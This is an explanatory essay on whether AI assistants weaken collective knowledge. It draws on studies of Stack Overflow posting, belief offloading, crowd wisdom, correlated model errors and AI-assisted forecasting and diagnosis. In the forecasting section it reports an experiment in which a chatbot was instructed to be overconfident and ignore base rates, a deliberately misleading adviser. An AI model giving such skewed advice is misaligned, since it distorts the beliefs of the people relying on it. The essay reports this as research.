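# Do helpful AI intermediaries weaken collective information aggregation?

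## What does a group lose when a question goes to an AI and not to other people?

Information aggregation combines what many people separately know into a shared belief, price, record or decision. Traders do this when their trades set a price, jurors when they agree on a verdict, and thousands of encyclopedia editors when they each add the little they know. People also helped aggregate information by asking ordinary questions on the web. Someone who could not fix a program asked in a forum, or searched for a page where somebody else had already asked, and the questions and answers stayed online for others to find.

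Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have taken many of those questions to an AI intermediary (an AI system that answers them directly) instead of asking other people or consulting their work. The answer is often quicker and better than a stranger's. It is also private, which raises the worry that a group whose members all get good answers this way may come to know less as a group.

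In 2024, Jason Burton of Copenhagen Business School and 27 co-authors warned in *Nature Human Behaviour* that language models (the systems behind chatbots) could weaken people's motivation to contribute to shared stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*. They also feared that a model that learned mostly from majority opinion may create a false consensus, leaving its readers thinking that everyone agrees. The same article also lists expected benefits. Models can bring more people into a discussion by translating and helping them write, and can summarise what they think. The models learned from the kind of public exchange that they may now replace, and Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How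 Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* describes them as products of collective intelligence as well as tools for it.

### One question, two routes

Suppose a programmer, Mara, has a program that reads dates from customers' spreadsheets. After an update to the software library it uses for this, the program starts reading 3 April as 4 March.

If Mara takes the public route, she searches first and may find an answer already posted. *Stack Overflow Launches* (Joel on Software, 2008) describes how Joel Spolsky, who created Stack Overflow with Jeff Atwood, tried to post a question during the site's test period and found it already there with good answers. If Mara finds nothing, she cuts her code down to the few lines that cause the problem and posts them. An hour later, somebody suggests a setting that restores the date order. Somebody else says she should stop guessing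 and make customers use an unambiguous format. A commenter warns that the setting fails on files from an old version of Excel, and the person who suggested it edits the answer. Eight months later, a stranger searches for the same problem and fixes it in two minutes.

Mara pastes her code into a private chat with an AI assistant, which spots the changed default and rewrites the line. Nobody scolds her for a badly phrased question. She keeps a working program and whatever she learned, and the transcript stays on a company's servers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) measured a fall in Stack Overflow posting after ChatGPT's release. They point out that data from conversations with an AI belong to the model's owner and are not added to the pool that anyone can read.

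The chat may still help others. If the company trains its next model on the transcript, Mara helps the stranger in Lisbon without either of them knowing. Vincent and Pham call this arrangement a "quasi-enclosure" in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, a post on the newsletter Data Leverage. Effort that might have gone into a common pool goes into a private one, and the public gets the benefit back as a subsidised service that the owner can reprice or withdraw at any time.

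### Four by-products of asking in public

Mara wanted correct dates. The forum exchange gave her those and produced four other things that she had not set out to make.

Public questions show what people do not know. If forty programmers post about the same date problem in a week, the library's maintainers learn that their new default is confusing, and anyone who writes tutorials learns what to explain. Stack Overflow also had a page that listed unanswered questions. If the forty programmers ask an AI assistant in private chats instead, the company that runs it could count their questions, but the library's maintainers cannot see them.

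The answer also became a searchable record. Joel on Software's *The Stack Overflow Age* (2018) explains that the founders designed the site mainly for the thousands who would later read an answer, rather than for the one person who asked. Three months after launch, 81% of its traffic already came from search engines, according to Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow is a Wiki* (2008). These visitors were looking up existing questions rather than asking new ones. Stack Overflow's *the wikipedia of long tail programming questions* (2011) urged members to write general versions of common questions and close exact duplicates, on the view that a question could stay useful to others for decades.

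The group also loses shared checking of answers. Spolsky complained that on older forums, a decent answer might contain a serious security bug and still turn up in search results for years. His remedy was votes and edits. In her chat, Mara can only test whether the code runs. That will catch a wrong date, but it will probably miss a security hole or a failure on files she doesn't have. If she finds a mistake and tells the assistant, the next person to get the same wrong answer may never benefit from her correction.

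Finally, readers of the page saw several views. Spolsky asked members to post rival suggestions as separate answers so that others could vote on each. Mara's page offers a quick setting and, beside it, an argument that her whole approach is wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, similarly contrasts search engines, whose ranked lists show competing sources by default, with conversational systems, which merge them into a single synthesis. Mara can get three different approaches from an assistant, but she has to think to ask for them.

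Using AI does not in itself cause any of these losses. Vincent and Pham imagine two equally good assistants, one that sends its transcripts to a public pool and one that keeps them for its owner. A user would notice no difference between them.

### Signals, precision and shared mistakes

In economics and statistics, a private signal is evidence that only one person has about a question. The commenter who had seen the setting fail on old Excel files had a private signal, and the forum gave them a place to share it.

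Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so a more precise estimate is more reliable. Suppose Tom and Sara guess a parcel's weight in kilograms, and neither tends to guess high or low. If Tom's errors have a variance of 4 (he is typically about two kilograms out), his precision is 1/4. If Sara's have a variance of 1, her precision is 1. Averaging independent estimates, weighting each by its precision, gives an estimate whose precision is the sum of theirs, so the average of four independent guesses as imprecise as Tom's is as precise as Sara's guess.

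How much a group gains by combining its guesses depends on how independent their errors are. Error correlation measures how much those errors lean the same way, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If four people each lift a parcel to guess its weight, their errors partly cancel when the guesses are averaged. If they all read the same faulty scale, the correlation is near 1, and the average is hardly more accurate than a single guess.

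Sensible people can fail to pool what they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Ann, Bob, Carol and many others decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something new. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not why.

1. Ann follows her own signal.
2. Bob can work out Ann's signal from her choice. If his own agrees, he does as she did. If it contradicts hers, the evidence balances and he tosses a coin.
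3. If Ann and Bob both adopted, Carol adopts too, even when her own signal is against it, because one contrary signal cannot outweigh what she infers from the pair of them.
4. Carol's choice therefore tells the next person nothing about her signal. That person faces exactly the problem she faced, and so does everybody after.

If Ann and Bob choose differently, their evidence cancels out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. Eventually one of these successive pairs agrees, and everyone after them copies their choice. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the line ends up copying the wrong choice in about a quarter of cases, however many people join it. Ann alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand people do only slightly better than one. If they could also see each other's signals, they would almost certainly get it right.

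This example doesn't involve an AI, but it applies to Mara's two routes. A colleague who looks at her repaired program sees which fix she chose, while someone who reads the forum page also sees the evidence for that fix and the case against it.

### Why each user can gain while the group loses

An externality is an effect of someone's action on others that the person has no private reason to take into account. A cyclist who drags a fallen branch off the path to get past also helps everyone behind her. If her bicycle is light enough to lift over the branch, she can get past without clearing the path for anyone else. Similarly, an AI assistant makes it easier for people to get answers to their own questions without doing anything that also helps others.

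Suppose that posting in public takes Mara half an hour longer than asking an assistant, and that her page would save 200 later readers ten minutes each. The readers would gain about 33 hours in total, but Mara would gain none of that time, so she understandably asks the assistant. *Networks* (2016), a survey of network economics, makes the general point about social learning that people don't consider what others could learn from their actions when deciding what to do. Stack Overflow tried to narrow the gap between what contributors and readers gain by giving people who answered reputation points, which brought them moderation powers. Finance has a similar problem in dark trading, where investors trade without first showing their orders to the public market.

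However, the sum assumes that the 200 readers still need the page. If the assistant can fix the date problem for each of them in three minutes, Mara's silence doesn't hurt them. Readers lose out when the assistant has no good answer, especially when the problem is new, for example because the library changed last week and nobody has written about it. Somebody then has to work out the answer, and whether anyone else learns it depends on where that person records it.

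Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe this kind of effort as producing private and public benefits at once. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. When an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do as well or better, and that addition to medical knowledge may be lost. But Kallel and El Louadi also warn against assuming that the saved effort disappears. If the doctor spends it on harder cases and shares what she finds, medical knowledge could grow.

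### Belief offloading

A more recent form of the concern focuses more on how people form beliefs than on what they stop contributing. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define "belief offloading" as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, keep or revise a belief. With AI, they look for three conditions: the person adopts the belief because of the system's output, then reasons or acts on it, and is still guided by it after the conversation ends. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a case that only partly meets the conditions can still matter.

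Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps shopping there, and in time she and others see her as a Waitrose sort of person, although the cheaper ALDI would have suited her own values better. If she had asked for a comparison of price and quality and then picked ALDI, the chatbot would have done the search, but she would have made the judgement herself. They call that delegation and consider it far less troubling.

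The effect on one shopper could extend to a society because most people who use chatbots use one of the same few. A change to one model could therefore shift many people's beliefs in the same direction, and their errors would become more correlated. People would agree without having discussed anything, and someone who counted how many agreed would mistake one source for thousands of independent confirmations.

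People have always taken beliefs from priests, newspapers and textbooks, but Guingrich and colleagues reply that a chatbot composes and frames a claim for the particular user, whereas a human witness passes on a belief they already hold. That difference may matter for the individual. For the group, it seems more important that many people rely on the same source, which is also true to some extent of a dominant textbook. Their paper is conceptual and leaves the size and even the direction of the effects as empirical questions.

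### What would count as evidence of harm

Posts are easy to count, so arguments about harm tend to begin with them. But a fall in posts is only a fall in volume, the amount that people contribute. Three other quantities can move separately from it:

- Diversity is the range of different claims and approaches in circulation.
- Accuracy is how close the group's beliefs and decisions come to the truth.
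- Recorded knowledge is the stock of usable answers that people have written down where others can find them.

A drop in the number of posts would not reduce recorded knowledge if all the missing posts were duplicates. Diversity can also fall while accuracy rises, as it would if ten thousand people replaced their assorted errors with one correct answer. And the record can become outdated even if no pages are lost, because software changes and nobody updates the answers.

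Kallel and El Louadi add that falling posts could have two explanations. People may be doing less of the reasoning that others could use, or doing just as much of it in private chats and company wikis. We can't tell which from any single platform's figures. Vincent and Pham therefore ask separately whether people produce knowledge, how good it is, and where it ends up. A programmer with an AI coding tool might write more and better fixes but publish none of them. Whether that is a loss depends on the group, since a fix in a company's wiki is available only to its staff.

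In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of AI responses directly. They gave 27 AI systems 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the responses into some 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Their score, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i, is an effective number of distinct claims: four equally common claims score 4, while one claim with a 97% share and three with 1% each score about 1.2. Every system scored below the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5 scored highest of the systems, with an average of 2,621, but search averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, and Wright and colleagues consider that gap a minimum. It may have narrowed since, because scores had risen over time in most model families and the newest systems tested date from 2025. The comparison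 also covers the claims a whole population could encounter, and one person who reads only the top search result won't encounter 3,110 of them. A wider range of claims may also simply contain more false ones.

Accuracy is the closest measure of what a group knows, but it is the hardest to observe on the open web because nobody has an answer key for most questions. The cleanest test is to give comparable groups the same questions, let some of the groups use an AI assistant, and score both each group's joint answer and its members' individual answers. If the assistant weakens aggregation while helping individuals, members of the groups that use it would score higher than members of the other groups, but their joint answers would score lower.

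## Why can better-informed individuals make a less accurate crowd?

When people all read the same faulty scale, averaging their readings does little to reduce the error. A good shared source can cause a milder version of this problem. Each person's error gets smaller, but fewer errors cancel out in the average, so the crowd's answer can get worse even though every member's answer has improved.

### Galton's ox and Condorcet's jury

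At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess the weight of a fat ox after slaughter and dressing, and the best guessers won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 lb, while the ox weighed 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's papers and, in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the ox's weight to 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb.

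Individual guesses were much further off, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly the typical distance from the mean) of about 62 lb. If 787 people guess independently, with no shared tendency to go high or low, their mean should miss by about 62/√787, or 2.2 lb. A near miss would therefore have been expected, though an exact hit took some luck. One contest can't show whether crowds usually lack a shared tendency. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) similarly criticizes the wider literature because much of its evidence consists of anecdotes like Galton's.

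Galton preferred the median to the mean because a majority of guessers would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Extreme guesses also affect the median less, as Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. If one visitor had guessed a million pounds, the median would hardly have moved, but the mean would have more than doubled.

For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's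 jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a figure of 93.8% for fourteen such voters, with ties settled at random. The effect reverses when each voter's chance of being right is below one half. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate.

Now suppose that all fourteen voters ask the same AI assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each voter's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 93.8% to 80%, because the voters are now all right or all wrong together. (With only three voters, the majority would still improve slightly, from 78.4% to 80%.) Their agreement is also much weaker evidence, since voters who copy the assistant are always unanimous. They are wrong one time in five, whereas a unanimous vote by fourteen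 independent voters with 70% accuracy would be wrong about seven times in a million.

### Crowd error, individual error and diversity

For numerical guesses, the diversity prediction theorem relates the accuracy of a crowd to the accuracy of its members. Write θ for the true value, xᵢ for each of n guesses and x̄ for their mean. Then:

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

In words, crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity, where diversity is the variance of the guesses around their own mean. The name comes from Scott Page's book *The Difference* (2007), but statisticians already knew the equation in another form, as Becker (2018) notes in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*.

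Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 105 and 120.

- Their mean is 105, so the crowd error is 5² = 25.
- Their individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175.
- Their squared distances from the mean are 225, 0 and 225, so diversity is 150.

The crowd error of 25 equals the average individual error of 175 minus the diversity of 150. All three people then point the same phone app at the jar and revise their guesses to 106, 107 and 108. Average individual error drops to about 49.7 and diversity drops to about 0.7, so crowd error nearly doubles to 49. Although the person who had guessed 105 is now slightly further off, the other two are much closer. The three are better informed on average, but their joint answer is less accurate.

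Diversity can't be negative, so by this squared measure a crowd's mean is never less accurate than its average member. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't require anyone to be independent or competent. It doesn't mean that a group should seek disagreement for its own sake, because diversity and crowd error can rise together. If the person who guessed 120 had said 150 instead, diversity would have risen from 150 to 650 and crowd error from 25 to 225.

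### How much a shared source costs

The theorem applies to guesses that people have already made. To predict how a crowd will do, we need the error correlation. Suppose that each person's error averages zero and has standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error of the crowd's average is the sum of n individual errors divided by n. Its variance contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people:

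Variance of the average = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the crowd grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches ρσ². Adding more people cannot reduce it below that level, because they all share the remaining error.

Suppose that without AI, people's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and are independent. With a shared AI assistant, the standard deviation falls to 6 but the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the standard deviation of the crowd's error in each case.

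| People in the crowd | Without AI | With a shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

The assistant makes someone working alone much more accurate and groups of three or four slightly more accurate, but it makes groups of five or more less accurate. For a hundred people, it raises the crowd error from 1.0 to about 4.3. Even a million people with the assistant would be less accurate than six without it.

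The numbers are invented, but sensible people could produce them. If an assistant's errors had a standard deviation of about 7.4, and everyone blended a private guess with its answer, giving the answer 58% of the weight, people's errors would have a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. That weighting is reasonable, because the weight that would make each person most accurate is slightly higher, about 65%, by the rule for combining one's own opinion with an independent one in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024).

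The loss of accuracy depends on taking a simple average without correcting for the shared source. If the organiser knew what the assistant had answered and how much weight people had given it, she could subtract its share, recover the hundred private guesses and bring the crowd error back to 1.0. She couldn't do this if people had gone straight to the assistant instead of making their own guesses.

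The example also assumes that unaided people's errors are independent, which makes the unaided crowd look more accurate than it would be. People who have read the same newspapers and had the same geography lessons make some of the same mistakes. For a hundred people, the assistant would make the crowd more accurate if unaided errors correlated above about 0.17. At 0.2, the unaided crowd's error would be about 4.6, and the assistant would reduce it slightly. So judging whether an AI makes a crowd less accurate requires knowing how much people's errors correlated before they used it, as well as after. Spreading people across several assistants would help only to the extent that the assistants make different mistakes, and AI models' errors overlap too.

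### What happens when people see each other's answers

Before chatbots existed, psychologists and sociologists studied shared influence by letting people see one another's estimates. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and split them into twelve groups of twelve. Each group answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates per question and earned money for each estimate that came close.

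For two questions, students learned nothing about the others' estimates between rounds. For another two, they saw the group's average from the previous round, and for the last two, they saw everyone's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues rotated the questions so each appeared in every condition.

The students' guesses were often several times too high or too low, which made ordinary averages almost useless. There had been 198 murders, but the mean first guess was 838 because a few guesses were huge. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives less weight to the huge ones. For the murder question, the geometric mean was 174. It was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%, so the students tended to err in the same direction even though they had made these first guesses independently and in private.

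Seeing other people's estimates sharply reduced diversity without significantly reducing the crowd's error. It also left the true answer closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the twelve estimates were above the truth and how many were below, and using the smaller count as the score. A score of 6 means the truth was in the middle of the estimates, and 0 means it was outside their range. Social information lowered the score by about one, while the students became more confident.

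The crowds' error fell slightly, although the paper's title suggests that they became less accurate. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls and crowd error does not rise, the average individual has improved. A 2011 reanalysis by Farrell, which Becker describes, confirmed this improvement. The loss of diversity also removed a useful warning. An outsider who saw twelve confident people clustered around one figure would have had good reason to trust them, but would have been less likely than before to be right to do so.

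### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment that varied who could influence whom. They recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities from a picture, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered once alone, then revised twice, and earned more money for more accurate answers.

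In thirteen decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer before revising. Thirteen more groups had a star shape, with one randomly chosen person at the centre who saw the average answer of the other 39. Those 39 saw only the central person's answer. Eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

The table shows the average error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of people's first answers to the question. For the star groups, it splits the questions by whether the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth or away from it.

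| Group | Before revising | After revising |
|---|---|---|
| No social information | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Decentralised exchange therefore made the crowd somewhat more accurate, even though the spread of answers fell by 43%. Individuals improved more, with their average error falling from 0.99 to 0.76. Becker and colleagues attribute the crowd's gain to more accurate people changing their answers less, which pulled the group's average towards them. This pattern held after allowing for how close people's answers already were to their neighbours', and groups in which it was stronger improved more.

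In the star groups, whether the group became more accurate depended almost entirely on the person at the centre. That person didn't have to be accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central guess of 120 still pulls the mean toward the truth. The experimenters also couldn't have picked a reliable person for the centre, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04).

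An AI assistant that everybody consults occupies a similar central position. It may well be more reliable than a randomly chosen stranger, which would make it a better centre. But everyone in these experiments wrote down an answer before seeing anybody else's, and people who begin by asking an assistant skip that step.

### How both experiments can be right

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both, social information greatly reduced diversity and individuals became more accurate, while the crowd's error changed much less. Becker used simulations based on the Zurich data to argue that the earlier study was too small to detect a crowd improvement as large as the one his team found. A modest gain would be consistent with the slight fall in error that Lorenz and colleagues saw but could not clearly distinguish from chance.

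The false reassurance that worried Lorenz and colleagues also appears in the larger experiment. Before the decentralised groups exchanged answers, the typical error of their mean was about 0.7 times the spread of their answers (0.70 against 0.96). Afterwards it was about 1.1 times the spread (0.62 against 0.55). The mean had moved closer to the truth, but the spread had shrunk more. Anyone who judged the crowd's reliability by how closely its members agreed would therefore have been more overconfident after the exchange.

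Pilgrim and Becker apply the diversity prediction theorem before and after people communicate, and find that the change in individual error equals the change in crowd error plus the change in diversity. With the jar of sweets, crowd error rose by 24 and diversity fell by about 149, so individual error fell by about 125. Individuals can improve while the crowd gets worse if diversity falls by more than crowd error rises.

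They then reanalysed data from six experiments, including both of these, covering 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. Diversity fell in 90% of the cases. In decentralised groups and open discussions, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their crowd's answer became less accurate. In star groups whose crowd answer got worse, individuals improved no more often than chance would predict. The most accurate people usually gained from communication too, so the average improvement did not just come from weak guessers gaining at the expense of strong ones.

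Communication improves crowds much less reliably than it improves individuals. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker found that it made individual forecasts more accurate but barely changed the group's average. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the same degree of network centralisation could help or harm a crowd, depending on how its members' guesses were distributed before they communicated.

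## What have experiments with AI advisers found about individual and group accuracy?

If advice from an AI works like advice from other people, it should improve individual accuracy more reliably than group accuracy. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both effects in one experiment. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a US share index, the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. All of them could consult a chatbot.

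One group used a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, that was told to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record). A second group used the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group used a much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

### Better forecasters, and an unclear result for the crowd

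Both GPT-4 assistants made individuals more accurate. Average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one, even though the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When the researchers asked each assistant directly about the migrants, the superforecasting assistant's answer was 20% too high and the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high.

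The Bitcoin question explains much of the oddity. The right answer was a very large number, and many people seem to have entered numbers closer to the price of one bitcoin. The overconfident assistant's users gave far larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the right answer. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced individual error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Some of the benefit may have come from learning roughly how big the answer should be. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause.

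Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether AI advice harmed group accuracy by using each group's median answer to each question. The table shows the results next to the individual errors, in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| | Control | Superforecasting AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group error, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
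| Individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group error, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The researchers had predicted that the assistants would harm the crowd's accuracy, but they found no consistent sign of this. The exception came when they excluded the Bitcoin question. Users of the overconfident assistant were then individually more accurate than people in the control group, but their group error was nearly twice as large. Shared errors can produce this pattern. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and they had designed the assistant to mislead.

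This test would probably have detected a large shared error on every question, because each group had hundreds of members, enough for most of their separate errors to cancel and leave mainly the error they shared. But it could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy, or one that affects only some kinds of question. With six questions, there were only six chances to see whether an assistant pulls people towards the truth or away from it, and recruiting more forecasters would not change that. Dropping one question was enough to reverse the overconfident assistant's result.

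The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and it didn't measure error correlation. The superforecasting group's accuracy may have held up because its members' errors stayed diverse, or because better individual forecasts made up for lost diversity. It's also not entirely clear from the paper whether the researchers scored each group's median forecast, which would give the crowd's error, or took the median of its members' individual errors. If people guess 90, 105 and 120 for the jar of 100 sweets, the median guess is off by 5, but the median individual error is 10.

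### Cancer diagnosis, with help before or during the task

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, measured shared mistakes more directly. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten lung cases. Each then judged whether the growths in 30 further CT scans were benign or malignant. The AI system marked each growth, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

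The researchers randomly assigned trainees to receive this help in the workshop, during the diagnoses, at both stages or at neither. They then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took the majority verdict on each scan. For comparison, they calculated how often the majority would have been right if the members' errors had been independent.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent | Shortfall (points) |
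|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

AI help made both individuals and committees more accurate in every case. Help in the workshop slightly increased the shortfall from shared errors, but the gain in individual accuracy outweighed that increase. Help during the diagnoses cut the shortfall by more than half, contrary to the worry that AI help would increase it.

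The unaided trainees' errors were far from independent, because most of them misread certain scans. When one trainee misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 in the group also misread it, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. With help only in the workshop, the average was 41 against an expected 24, so errors were about as concentrated as without help. With help only during the diagnoses, it was 26 against an expected 20.

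The timing probably mattered because trainees who had help only in the workshop all saw the same ten annotated cases, could learn the same rules from them, and later had nothing to correct them on scans where those rules failed. Trainees who had help during the diagnoses got a new opinion on each scan and could still examine the scan themselves. They disagreed with the AI 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. The AI could therefore correct mistakes that most of them shared without passing on all of its own mistakes.

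He and colleagues suggest that comparing their own reading with the AI's also helped trainees develop more individual ways of judging scans. A second experiment, with 240 new trainees, gives this some support. One group had AI help on the first 15 scans and none on the last 15. On those last scans, its members were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had AI help. Its committees were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for committees of trainees who never had AI help. The shortfall was again about half as large. The AI gave no opinion on these scans, so it can't have been correcting trainees' answers one by one. However, the experiments did not measure how trainees reasoned.

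The three-person committees were formed only in calculations, and their members never discussed a case. Shared errors would also do more harm in larger groups. Committees with AI help at only one stage were more accurate overall than unaided committees because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more cancers. Unaided committees missed 17.5% of cancers, compared with 23.0% for those with help only in the workshop and 21.6% for those with help only during the diagnoses. Only committees with help at both stages missed fewer cancers than unaided ones, at 9.1%.

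### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A crowd that consults several AI systems instead of one may gain little protection from their errors, because the systems often make similar ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after the outcomes were known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and this hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that correlation, averaging the three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

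However, part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measured error. Suppose two forecasters each say 50% before every toss of a fair coin. Their errors are always identical, so the correlation is 1, although neither has made a mistake. Real events also include surprises that no one could have foreseen, and these push everyone's errors in the same direction. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes the human range from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions.

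Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, and they also show shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial, and larger among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also contributed to that gap.

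Crowds of models can still forecast well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. With only 31 questions, however, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

### Did the models' errors reach human forecasters?

Shared errors among models harm a human crowd only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. For each question, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 2022 with the first from February 2023 onwards, and checked whether the crowd had moved towards the three models' later forecasts.

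The crowd's forecast had moved towards the models', but it had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts tend to do when news arrives. After Spiro allowed for that, the crowd moved an estimated 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between the models' forecast and the crowd's earlier one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them, so the data are consistent with no influence. They also count against a large influence, since a crowd that was simply adopting the models' views would have moved much further.

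The study could have missed a small influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that a good test would need about 500 questions. The second forecast also came about two months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three models in the study existed. The result is therefore weak evidence about what years of routine use might do.

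Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, because the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The site publishes a type of median, so a minority who copied an AI might not have shifted that median.

Spiro's remaining test compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. If people were absorbing the models' biases, the two patterns should have grown more alike after ChatGPT's release. Instead, the correlation between them fell from 0.87 to −0.28, though this result rests on just five topics and could easily be chance. Spiro takes the earlier resemblance as a sign that the models had learned human biases from their training data. If so, a model might reinforce the errors a crowd already has, but this study did not detect that effect.

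### Adding people to a crowd of models

If models share many mistakes, adding a few people who make different mistakes may help. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 models to judge whether a news headline was genuine or had been altered, for example by swapping "men" and "women". People had done the same task in an earlier study.

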